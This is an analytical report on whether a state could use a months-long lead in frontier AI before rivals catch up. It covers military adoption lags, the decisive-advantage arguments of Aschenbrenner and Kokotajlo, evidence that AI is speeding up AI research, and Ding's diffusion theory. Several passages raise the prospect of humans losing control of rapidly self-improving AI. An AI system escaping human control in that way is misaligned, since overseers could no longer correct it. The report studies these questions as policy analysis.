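# Whether states could exploit a months-long AI advantage before it closes

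## The steps between a better model and its use by a state

A few companies in the United States and China build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The American companies have been ahead since at least 2023, by an average of seven months according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Both governments treat AI as a source of military and political power, so it matters whether a state that is a few months ahead could use its lead before the other catches up. The same question would apply to any two rivals, or if China led.

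A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. A technical lead is the number of months the side behind needs to build something as good as the leader's best current models. An adoption lag is the time between a capability existing and an organisation using it routinely and well. The fielded gap is the difference between the AI that two armed forces actually use, rather than between the best their countries have built.

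Adoption lags are not new. Kreps (2025) recounts in *AI on the Frontline* that laser-guided bombs worked in Vietnam well before American forces used them widely. Long testing, quarrels between the services and slow changes in how the services fought kept such systems in trials and niche roles for years. The United States still gained an edge from guided weapons because its rivals adopted them even more slowly. Clark, Patt and Crone, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, cite these weapons as a case in which a single military fielded a technology and enjoyed a temporary advantage. Civilian government is slow to adopt technology too. Vaintrob (2025) finds in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the US federal government is falling behind the private sector in its use of AI.

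### From a finished model to an effect on a rival

After a developer finishes training a new model, a state still has to obtain it, approve it for its networks, connect it to data and weapons, train people to use it and authorize an action. The model affects a rival only if that action works.

The US government has to buy access to frontier models because private companies own them. Stanley (2026), who leads the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, told the House Armed Services Committee that the office had cut the time it takes to award one flexible type of contract from years to as little as 45 days.

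Approval takes longer. Software needs an authority to operate, which is the government's formal permission to run on an official network. A single authorization can take 12 to 18 months, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026). The security review for this permission checks whether the software would endanger the network that hosts it. Separate tests are needed to find out whether the model does what its vendor claims and how it fails, since a model could pass the security review and still be bad at recognising tanks.

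An approved model needs operational data to help choose targets or plan supplies, but Kane and Chaudhry report that the Pentagon lacks a unified way of delivering that data to frontier models. Often the Pentagon cannot even train AI on data from its own operations, because its contracts with vendors did not secure the rights. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, points out that OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access to its models only through the cloud, so nobody can build them into weapons or sensors. A drone that must work without a connection has to carry its own computer, and small computers run weaker models, so some of the technical lead can be lost. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that the best object-detection models for such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions.

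People then have to learn the system and trust it. A defence official told Steckler that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces from Yemen, a warship captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using the system in combat. The update might have helped in that kind of fight.

Authorization happens at more than one level. American targeting doctrine calls for positive identification of the target, an estimate of civilian harm weighed against military necessity, and legal review before a commander decides on a strike. Above the commander, political leaders have to decide whether to use the lead at all, through threats, sabotage or war. AI can speed up the paperwork for a strike, but it is much less clear that it speeds up a president's decision to start a war.

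Even after leaders decide to adopt a technology, they may wait a long time before they can use it. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16 fighters to Ukraine, and leading Ukrainian pilots began training soon afterwards. The first jets arrived in August 2024, Steckler notes, and several more months passed before Ukraine could fly them consistently and see meaningful effects on the battlefield. It took this long even though the F-16 was a proven aircraft and Ukraine was fighting for its survival.

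Planners have the least control over the effect itself. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, with the help of Maven, a targeting system that incorporates Anthropic's Claude model. Steckler judges that the extra speed and scale did not lead to strategic success. Covert action can also be slow. Mateusz, a researcher writing for the group Convergence Analysis, observes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, took several years to prepare. Much of that work was gathering intelligence and setting up the conditions for the attack, which he expects to be harder to automate than writing the code.

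### A single window and a standing lead

How much this delay matters depends on the kind of lead. If one side makes a breakthrough, the other matches it seven months later, and nothing of comparable importance follows, the leader has a single window in which to use its advantage. If both sides keep improving and one stays seven months ahead, that side has a standing lead, and a government that misses its chance with one model gets another with the next.

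If AI development is accelerating, a constant lead of seven months amounts to more and more progress. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, an essay that corrects its author's own argument from 2019, illustrates this with two identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a highway, one three seconds behind the other. They are still three seconds apart at the top, but the distance between them has grown.

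Whether a lead in AI is brief or lasting depends partly on how AI improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that advocates of racing to build human-level AI seem to imagine a threshold of capability that gives whoever reaches it an overwhelming advantage over anyone just below it. If progress is more continuous, no single step gives such an advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) adds that if AI improves gradually, other states could start their own projects and keep rough military parity. The record since 2023 looks more like a lasting lead, since every frontier model came from the United States and Chinese models kept following. A sudden jump could still come later.

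Commentators often treat a continuing lead as if it were a single window. The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" militarily, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, similarly worries that the advantage "evaporates" before the American military has finished integrating the original model, because rivals can copy much of its ability by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

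This reasoning is sound where the leader must act before the rival has a comparable model. If the aim were to sabotage the rival's AI programme before it produced its own version, the leader would have seven months to complete every step from signing the contract to achieving the effect, and an adoption lag of 18 months would rule the plan out. For most military uses, though, the comparison omits the time the rival's armed forces would need to adopt their own model. Elbaum's own remedy relies on American developers continually renewing the lead. The Pentagon would negotiate a period of exclusive access before each important public release. Because new frontier models appear every four to six months, American developers would already be launching the next model by the time an adversary had copied and deployed the last.

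### The arithmetic of the fielded gap

For a standing lead, the sum is short:

fielded gap = technical lead + rival's adoption lag − own adoption lag

If a country has a technical lead of seven months and its developers finish a model in month 0, its rival has an equally good model in month 7. With an adoption lag of 12 months, the rival's armed forces are using that model well in month 19. If the leader's armed forces have an adoption lag of 18 months, the leader is ahead in the field by one month (7 + 12 − 18 = 1). If their lag is 24 months, the leader is five months behind in the field, despite having the better models (7 + 12 − 24 = −5).

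These lags are illustrative, not estimates for the American and Chinese armed forces. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, a US Army War College publication, gives some reason to assign the rival the shorter lag. It argues that American acquisition cannot match the pace of adaptation China achieves through military-civil fusion, its policy of drawing civilian firms into military work. That argument does not establish how many months either lag would last.

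If both sides have the same adoption lag, the fielded gap equals the technical lead, even if both armed forces take five years to adopt a model. Cutting the leader's lag by a month widens the fielded gap by a month, as does adding a month to its technical lead. A leader that is seven months ahead of a rival with a 12-month lag loses its advantage in the field if its own lag is 19 months or more.

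The formula treats adoption as a single delay with a clear end, but in practice the steps overlap. Training can begin before approval is complete, and a force that has already connected one model to its data may be able to replace it with a better one quickly. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires the department to adopt frontier models within 30 days of release. Kane and Chaudhry doubt that the department can evaluate them that quickly. If replacement did become routine, though, the lag for the tenth model would be far shorter than for the first.

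Lags also differ by use. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for generative AI, went from order to launch in 54 days and reached 1.7 million users within about six months, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). Adoption here also means using the tools well, which a user count does not establish. Autonomous drones take longer to field. Steckler identifies eight kinds of barrier to them, including unsolved technical problems and weak manufacturing capacity, and considers software-only tools simpler to build and spread. A country could easily be ahead in intelligence analysis and behind in drones at the same time, and a single figure for the fielded gap would hide that difference.

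One month of AI progress might make no visible difference in a battle. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", the advantage shifts to speed of deployment, access to operational data and willingness to use AI in real work. The size of the technical lead is also uncertain. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told the same outlet that China operates models it does not make public, so the true gap may be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

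### What would count as exploiting a lead

A state exploits a lead if it gets something it would not have got at parity. A modest gain could be better intelligence, with analysts finding more in the same intercepts and satellite images. Another could be bargaining power, which may require none of the military steps. The Cipher Brief reports that, around the time of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said productive talks with China about AI were possible "because we are in the lead". Bessent had an interest in saying so, but a rival's belief in the lead may be enough to win a concession.

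Military gains range from an edge in a limited clash to victory in a major war. Victory might still bring sizable losses, as in Mateusz's scenario, where the United States is strong enough to be sure of eventually defeating all of BRICS, the group of states that includes China and Russia.

The most extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for technological and other superiority great enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". This is a very high standard. Mateusz points out that the United States was stronger by every measure than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, yet failed in all three to secure the political outcome it wanted. The term also describes an ability, which its holder might never use. *Review of Soft Takeoff* notes that a state could be too cautious or too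 ethical to try, or could try and fail through bad luck. Those who expect AI to confer such an advantage have in mind something like the sequence in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025): the leader becomes able to neutralize its opponents' defences easily, uses that ability or the threat of it to stop every other AI programme, and so makes its position permanent.

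Some gains also last longer than others. An intelligence advantage fades as the rival catches up, while captured territory or the destruction of a weapons programme can outlast the lead that made it possible. A short lead is therefore most useful to a state that can quickly turn it into a lasting gain. But many lasting gains require force, which is the hardest to authorize and carries the greatest risk of retaliation.

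Observers disagree about how far up this scale a lead of months could take a state. Some think months could be decisive, because AI that speeds up AI research might turn a small lead into an enormous one. Others, including the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, think adopting a technology widely matters more than inventing it. A third group expects limited gains from a short lead unless it compounds, with each advance helping the leader reach the next one sooner.

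## The view that a few months could be decisive

People who think a few months could settle a contest between states expect AI to take over the work of improving AI. Each generation of systems would help build the next one sooner, in a feedback loop called an intelligence explosion. A rival that was only months behind when the loop began could soon face systems far more capable than its own.

### What Aschenbrenner and Amodei argued

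Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that if an intelligence explosion was rapid, "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because in that time one side might move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best human experts.

For longer leads, of one to three years, Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War as a comparison. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had, by his estimate, a 20- to 30-year technological lead, including guided munitions, night sights and early stealth aircraft. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expected superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade.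 At ten times the old speed, a three-year lead would equal about 30 years of ordinary progress, but a four-month lead would equal only a little over three years. His claim about months therefore depends on something more abrupt than a tenfold speed-up.

The view also depends on a state being able to win before it has deployed AI widely. Aschenbrenner suggested that the first superintelligent systems might be enough on their own. They might shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with a limited number of drones, or design new biological weapons. A state that could win this way would skip most of the slow steps between finishing a model and fielding it. Hacking fits this idea best because it needs no factories, though a person or an AI would still have to do the patient intelligence work that Stuxnet needed. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that unknown frictions could slow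 things down, and he did not estimate how long any of these routes would take. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a similar objection to Amodei's argument, asking how a marginal advantage in a frontier model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more cautious claim in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If export controls kept China from getting that many, only the United States and its allies would have such AI for a while. Because AI can help make smarter AI, he saw "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

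This argument depends heavily on China lacking chips. A shortage would hold China back in addition to its late start, so the argument has little bearing on a rival that is seven months behind but well supplied. Amodei also thought that if both countries had equally good AI, China might still pull ahead by directing more talent and money to military uses, so even on his account, model quality alone does not determine the military balance.

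Aschenbrenner has since founded Situational Awareness LP, an investment fund focused on AI, according to a course page from Aalborg University. Amodei still wants the United States to stay ahead. In May 2026 Anthropic set out two scenarios for 2028, one in which democracies have a "commanding lead" in the intelligence, adoption and worldwide distribution of AI models, and one in which China is close behind. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up, without giving up the American lead. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with ever less human help. He had earlier thought that this process could make a temporary lead durable. In the same essay he rejected a general pause, partly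 because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei calculated how fast progress would have to be for a lead of months to suffice. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already attempted it. He was answering people who thought that if AI advanced gradually, with many competing projects, nobody would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. He accepted their premise, which he took from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. His argument goes as follows:

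1. Several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state of the day could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. Kokotajlo guesses that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance against the whole world of 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860.
2. A state that had got 30 years ahead of everyone else could therefore have taken over the world, although no state ever managed to get that far ahead.
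3. If progress runs 10 times faster, three years bring as much change as 30 used to. If it runs 100 times faster, 0.3 years are enough, which is a little under four months.
4. A leading AI project could plausibly build up a lead of that length and keep it.

The last step needed the most defence, because it seems to require the leader to out-invent the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo used a toy model to argue that it doesn't. In the model, each project publishes or hoards the ideas it discovers, and can use its own hoard plus everything that anyone has published. The project with the biggest hoard is therefore ahead of every other project, even though the others together discover far more.

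Hoarding a technology works only if it stays secret. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo thought an AI company would find secrecy easier, because it is much smaller than a national economy and would have to keep its secrets for years instead of decades. He saw no reason for leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

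He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if AI progress was gradual. In his illustrative scenario, the leading companies stop publishing, and the front-runner's lead shrinks from a year to six months while progress accelerates. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. But a speed-up of 10 to 100 times would make them equal to 5 to 50 years, so only the faster part of his range would reach the 30 years he thought sufficient.

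The historical steps in the argument are rough. Kokotajlo wrote that he was no historian, and comparing a modern army with one from 30 years earlier leaves out what it would take to occupy and govern the world. Still, Christiano accepted part of the conclusion. He doubted that a company could get so far ahead, but agreed that a major power might, and that it could then win a war easily. He expected this to take less and less time as technological and economic progress sped up.

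### Why the lead shrinks when everyone speeds up

Kokotajlo withdrew his central argument in early 2021. He wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead measured in ideas the follower lacks with a lead measured in the time the follower needs to catch up. When everyone discovers ideas faster, the same number of ideas amounts to less time. He still maintained that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

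Suppose the leader is 120 ideas ahead and the follower discovers ten ideas a month. The follower needs 12 months to catch up. If AI raises the follower's pace to a hundred ideas a month, it needs only 1.2 months, or about five weeks. The lead that would be decisive also shrinks. If a 30-year lead would be decisive at ten ideas a month, that lead amounts to 3,600 ideas, which take three years to discover at a hundred a month.

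| Ideas discovered per month | Time to close a gap of 120 ideas | Time to close a decisive gap of 3,600 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 months | 30 years |
| 100 | about 5 weeks | 3 years |
| 1,000 | under 4 days | about 4 months |

At every speed, the leader has a thirtieth of the lead it needs. The original argument rests on the assumption that a project a year or more ahead when progress is slow would still be a year or more ahead when it is fast. To keep a one-year lead at a hundred ideas a month, the leader would have to increase its hoard from 120 ideas to 1,200.

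This can happen if the leader makes most of its progress itself and keeps it secret. In the toy model, a project's pace is proportional to the number of ideas it can use, so if nobody publishes anything, each project's stock of ideas grows exponentially. If the leader starts with *N* ideas and its stock grows at rate *k*, it has *N*e^(*kt*) ideas at time *t*. A follower on the same path but *T* behind has *N*e^(*k*(*t* − *T*)). As with the two identical cars on the ramp, the gap in ideas keeps growing, but the gap in time is always *T*.

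Kokotajlo then adds a wind that blows on both cars and provides 90 percent of the leading car's acceleration. The wind stands for published research. If the leader gets 90 public ideas a month and discovers ten of its own, while the follower gets the same 90 and discovers nine, the leader's advantage grows by one idea a month. After a year, its lead has grown from 120 ideas to 132, and the follower could still close the gap in about 40 days.

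The share of progress made by a single project is therefore crucial. Kokotajlo guessed that one company with 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough for a decisive strategic advantage. He also agreed with a commenter that spying and leaks might not keep pace with research, which would help the leader. He was unsure whether this would outweigh the automatic shrinking of the lead.

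Even perfect secrecy would only keep the lead at the same number of months. A constant American lead of seven months would be worth 30 years of progress at the old rate only if progress became about 51 times as fast.

### What a shorter window means for a state

If AI speeds up research but not security approval, testing or training, a state's lead shrinks while the time it needs to put a model into use stays the same. A state with a 12-month lead might just manage to approve a model and use it before its rival had anything comparable. If the same advantage in ideas lasts only five weeks, the state has no chance of doing so while a single authorization takes 12 to 18 months.

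A state with a standing lead is less exposed to this, but its advantage in the field also shrinks. If both armed forces take equally long to adopt new models, then when the technical lead falls from 12 months to 1.2, the gap between the models they have in the field also falls to 1.2 months. A rival that then adopts its models six weeks faster would be ahead in the field.

Amodei himself described this mismatch in June 2026, when *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. AI might also speed up the institutions' work, by testing software or preparing the paperwork for approval, but nobody has shown that the work would shrink as quickly as the window. People also have to learn the new systems and decide to trust them, and a better model does not obviously make them do that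 faster.

The leader may also want to use its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thought it might have to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its own systems, and that a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo now belongs, thinks the need is much greater. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, says that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead over China is far shorter than that. A state could use some of its lead against its rival while its safety researchers were still working, but it would have to rely on systems it did not yet know it could control.

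### The conditions for a decisive military advantage

*The Manhattan Trap* sets two conditions for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. Superintelligence must bring an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, and it must undermine existing deterrents, above all a rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. The paper assumes that both conditions hold and examines what would follow, but does not argue that they will hold. Aschenbrenner argued for the second condition, saying that better sensors could find submarines and mobile missile launchers.

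Katzke and Futerman think a state is more likely to gain a decisive advantage through a sudden leap than through gradual progress. If a front-runner pulled away slowly, the losing states would see the result coming and could turn to espionage or military force long before the advantage was complete. The benefits of gradual progress would also spread across borders. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the leader: if its rivals can steal its research, they may keep up, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack.

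A fast enough leap would leave rivals little time to do either, but *Against racing to AGI* questions whether any state could get far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI development as a series of capability levels. A state at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They give several reasons why a 15-level gap would be hard to open. If each improvement needs more computing power and data than the last, advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. Followers can also distil the leader's models or steal them. They report that AI companies' security is generally thought to be at two or three on a scale of one to five, where five means holding off the best-resourced state attackers. And a state that feared being left behind could sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

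They acknowledge that an intelligence explosion might open the gap anyway, if each new system found more efficient ways of training its successor and the gains did not run out. They answer that such rapid development would make humans more likely to lose control of the AI. A decisive strategic advantage requires someone to control the systems that provide it. They do not regard any of these points as conclusive, and claim only that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing often suggest.

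Their point about control bears most directly on a short lead. A leading state can guard its laboratories better and hide its work for a while, but progress fast enough to make a few months decisive would also leave it less time to check what it has built.

### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

By late 2026 there was direct evidence of faster progress at one leading company. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, and published its report on 5 November. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an index METR used to combine scores from many tests. From October 2025 they gained about 29 a year, roughly 1.9 times as many (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR changed its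 assumptions about how difficult the tests were, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9.

It is harder to tell how much of this acceleration is due to AI. METR concluded that changes in the growth of computing power could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report leaves out the supporting evidence. Other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the extra speed in October 2026, and stressed how uncertain that guess was.

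Five days after the report came out, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. This assumes that overall progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. All of them, including Kokotajlo, now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By then, a company would rather depend entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher sooner than the others did, had given only even odds of its arriving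 before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to reach the new dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gives summer 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their own detailed model gives February 2027 when restricted to scenarios that match the 1.7 figure. These results support one another less than they seem to, because METR's study influenced the forecasts more than anything else and some of the methods build on it directly. Before the study appeared, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave a speed-up that large by November 2026 a chance of under 4 percent, and the group has not been able to establish why its model was wrong.

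The measured acceleration is far below the speed that Kokotajlo's historical argument requires. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, a seven-month lead is worth about 13 months of earlier progress, not 30 years. METR's index also consists mostly of tests with clear goals and checkable answers. Progress could be much slower on different kinds of problems, such as finding a submarine or winning a battle. The case that a few months could be decisive therefore rests mainly on what would happen after AI had taken over research, which no one has yet observed.

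The acceleration is also public knowledge. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation, and that this was starting to happen across the industry. The Chinese article about METR's findings appeared a week after the report. If the speed-up continues, China's leaders will probably see it coming and have the kind of warning that *The Manhattan Trap* predicts rivals will act on.

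Faster research would help the United States pull away only if its developers gained more from it than China's did. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, suggests they might, because America's advantage in computing power, which he puts at about nine to one, matters more than its lead of a few months in research. As AI does more of the research, chips replace researchers. He estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. At that speed, a company starting from parity would be almost 11 months ahead after a year, measured in months of the slower company's work.

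That calculation assumes that no American models or methods leak to China. Parrack warns that China could wipe out much or all of the lead overnight by stealing either, and that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a state. Lifland and colleagues likewise think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher if an American company built one soon. With such theft, each American advance would speed up Chinese developers too.

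## The view that adoption matters more than invention

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks having the best model first matters less than most people suppose, and less than the argument that a few months' lead could be decisive assumes. In his account, a new technology shifts power between states when one of them spreads it through its whole economy faster and more thoroughly than the others, whoever invented it. Because that spread takes decades, a head start of a few months would hardly matter.

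### How a general-purpose technology shifts economic power

Ding's theory applies to general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. Such a technology keeps improving for a long time, has many different uses across many industries, and delivers its full benefits only when other things change along with it. Almost every industry uses screws, but they don't qualify because their only use is to fasten things together.

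The gains from a new technology come late because they depend on other changes. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) gives the example of factory electrification. A steam-powered factory ran all its machines from one central engine, through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with a single electric motor saved very little energy. The big gains came only when factories gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the work to suit, changes that also depended on better machine tools and central power stations. Industry got its first dynamos in the 1870s, but electricity did not have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

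Scholars who hold the older "leading-sector" account think a state rises by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries and keeping most of the profits. They look at research spending, patents and star scientists, and worry about secrets leaking abroad. Ding instead looks at how many ordinary businesses use the new technology and whether the country trains enough engineers to help them do it. During the First Industrial Revolution, some of that training came from night lectures at mechanics' institutes, and in the computer age it came from computer science degrees. In a podcast interview that Kuo (2025) published as *Transcript*, Ding said technological leadership depends less on who has the most brilliant Silicon Valley than on who best connects it to places like Iowa City, where he grew up.

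### Why the United States overtook its rivals and Japan did not

Ding set out the theory in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*. Five scholars discuss the book's historical cases in Drezner, Wei and colleagues' *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable in the journal Asia Policy that ends with a reply from Ding.

In the late nineteenth century Britain was the leading industrial economy, and Germany and the United States were both catching up. The United States overtook Britain, even though Germany was the stronger candidate by the leading-sector account because its scientists and companies dominated the new chemical industry.

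Ding's explanation is the spread of machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal. Accurate machine tools let factories make interchangeable parts, so workers no longer had to file each piece by hand to fit. The tools also moved easily between industries, because a machine that shaped gun parts could shape parts for sewing machines and, later, bicycles. American colleges trained many mechanical engineers in standard methods, and the engineers carried these methods from company to company. Even in chemicals, where Germans had made the celebrated discoveries, Americans did better at applying basic processes across many industries.

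Germany's experience with electricity shows that a country can install a technology without getting the most from it. Electric motors accounted for under 5 percent of installed power in American factories in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. German factories switched at a similar rate, going from 20 percent in 1907 to 76 percent in 1933. They were still less productive than American factories, according to Ding and Dafoe, because they integrated electricity into their work less efficiently.

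The American case does not isolate the effect of engineers and machine tools, since the United States also had a huge domestic market and plentiful raw materials. Japan in the 1980s is a clearer test. Japanese companies led the world in consumer electronics and other new industries, so on the leading-sector account, Japan should have overtaken the United States. But computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, and in the 1990s American productivity surged while Japan fell back.

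David Kang, one of the reviewers, offered a simpler explanation: Japan had far fewer people than the United States and was never likely to match it. China has four times the American population, so it could match the United States with a quarter of the American output per person. Ding replied that Japan had come closer than this suggests. In the early 1990s its economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's, and its output per person reached about 85 percent of the American level. China's economy is now around 65 percent of the size of America's, and it is further behind in efficiency than Japan was. With these figures Ding rebuts the claim that Japan was never a serious challenger, but they do not rule out Kang's other suggestion, that Japan stagnated because its governments would not carry out economic reforms.

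### China's diffusion deficit

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy, a government or an armed force. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it is good at inventing technologies but much worse at spreading them.

Ding's evidence starts with the 2020 Global Innovation Index, in which the World Intellectual Property Organization ranks countries on dozens of indicators. He sorted the relevant indicators into two groups: innovation, such as the quality of a country's top three universities, and diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world rankings in each group.

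| Average world ranking, 2020 | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity to innovate | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Capacity to spread innovations | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China ranked almost level with the United States in innovation but about 20 places lower in diffusion. It ranked 83rd in the world for access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018 more than 85 percent of American companies used cloud computing, over double the Chinese rate. Ding also counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, his minimum standard for training competent AI engineers. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 such universities and China had 29. He acknowledged exceptions, including mobile payments and high-speed rail, which China had rolled out on a vast scale.

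Ding compares this with American misjudgements of the Soviet Union. After Sputnik, the first satellite, American officials were alarmed that the Soviet Union was producing about twice as many science PhDs as the United States. By 1970 the Soviet Union also spent a larger share of its national product on research than any other country. But Soviet industry made poor use of what Soviet scientists invented. Ding's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2024) quotes a 1969 CIA assessment that found no major branch of Soviet industry where the technology in use was, on average, as good as in the West. By the 1970s, Soviet productivity growth had clearly slowed.

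The evidence about China is weaker than the historical parallel. Most of the figures date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT, and cover older technologies such as cloud computing and industrial software. A country's place in the two groups depends on how Ding sorted the indicators. Counting universities also leaves out how many engineers each one trains. Ding's *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) makes the same case at greater length, but it too appeared before the rapid spread of AI agents.

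Ding told the Senate that China trailed "years, not months" behind in large language models, a view he shared with the researchers Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao, but Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023. His broader prediction, that the American lead would endure, has held so far. But if China could close most of the gap in invention that quickly, its gap in adoption may also be smaller than it was in 2020. National averages are also a poor guide to China's armed forces, which have been undergoing their own reforms.

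### How electricity changed armed forces

*Engines of Power* extends the theory to war. Ding wrote it with Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. They think scholars have paid too much attention to single inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, and too little to technologies that change almost everything an armed force does. Their test case is electricity, from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War.

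Electricity had dozens of military uses, most of them modest. French defenders used searchlights to reveal the Prussian army besieging Paris in 1870. Telegraphs let generals coordinate armies too large to command by messenger. By 1914, about half the ships in Britain's battle fleet could fire their main guns together from one central position, using electrical instruments that calculated the range. Battleships could hardly have fought at long distances without such systems, but no single device gave the advantage.

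People at the time expected something more dramatic. Magazines predicted electric rays of destruction, and the inventor of the Gatling gun imagined a machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. Experts also misjudged less dramatic inventions. Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer with more than 130 electrical and mechanical inventions, did as much as anyone to electrify the US Navy. In 1904 he asserted that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", but within ten years ships could barely operate without it.

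Some of electricity's military effect came through factories. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes when the First World War began, and by the end its factories were building 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe attribute such surges to cheap electricity, although wartime orders and government money also mattered. They also cite the political scientist Michael Beckley, who studied hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively.

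The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to integrate it fully. Some of the resistance came from senior officers, who had been masters of their own ships and did not want orders from shore. Congress, President Wilson and the First World War eventually forced the change. Air forces took even longer. Germany gave its air force a complete set of radio equipment in 1938, half a century after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves.

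Ding and Dafoe calculate that if AI follows the same timetable as electricity, counting from the deep learning advances of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s. They add that countries may now be adopting new technologies faster. The date is best treated as a measure of how slowly countries adopted electricity, since AI doesn't need new wiring in every building.

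### Russia's early success with radio jamming

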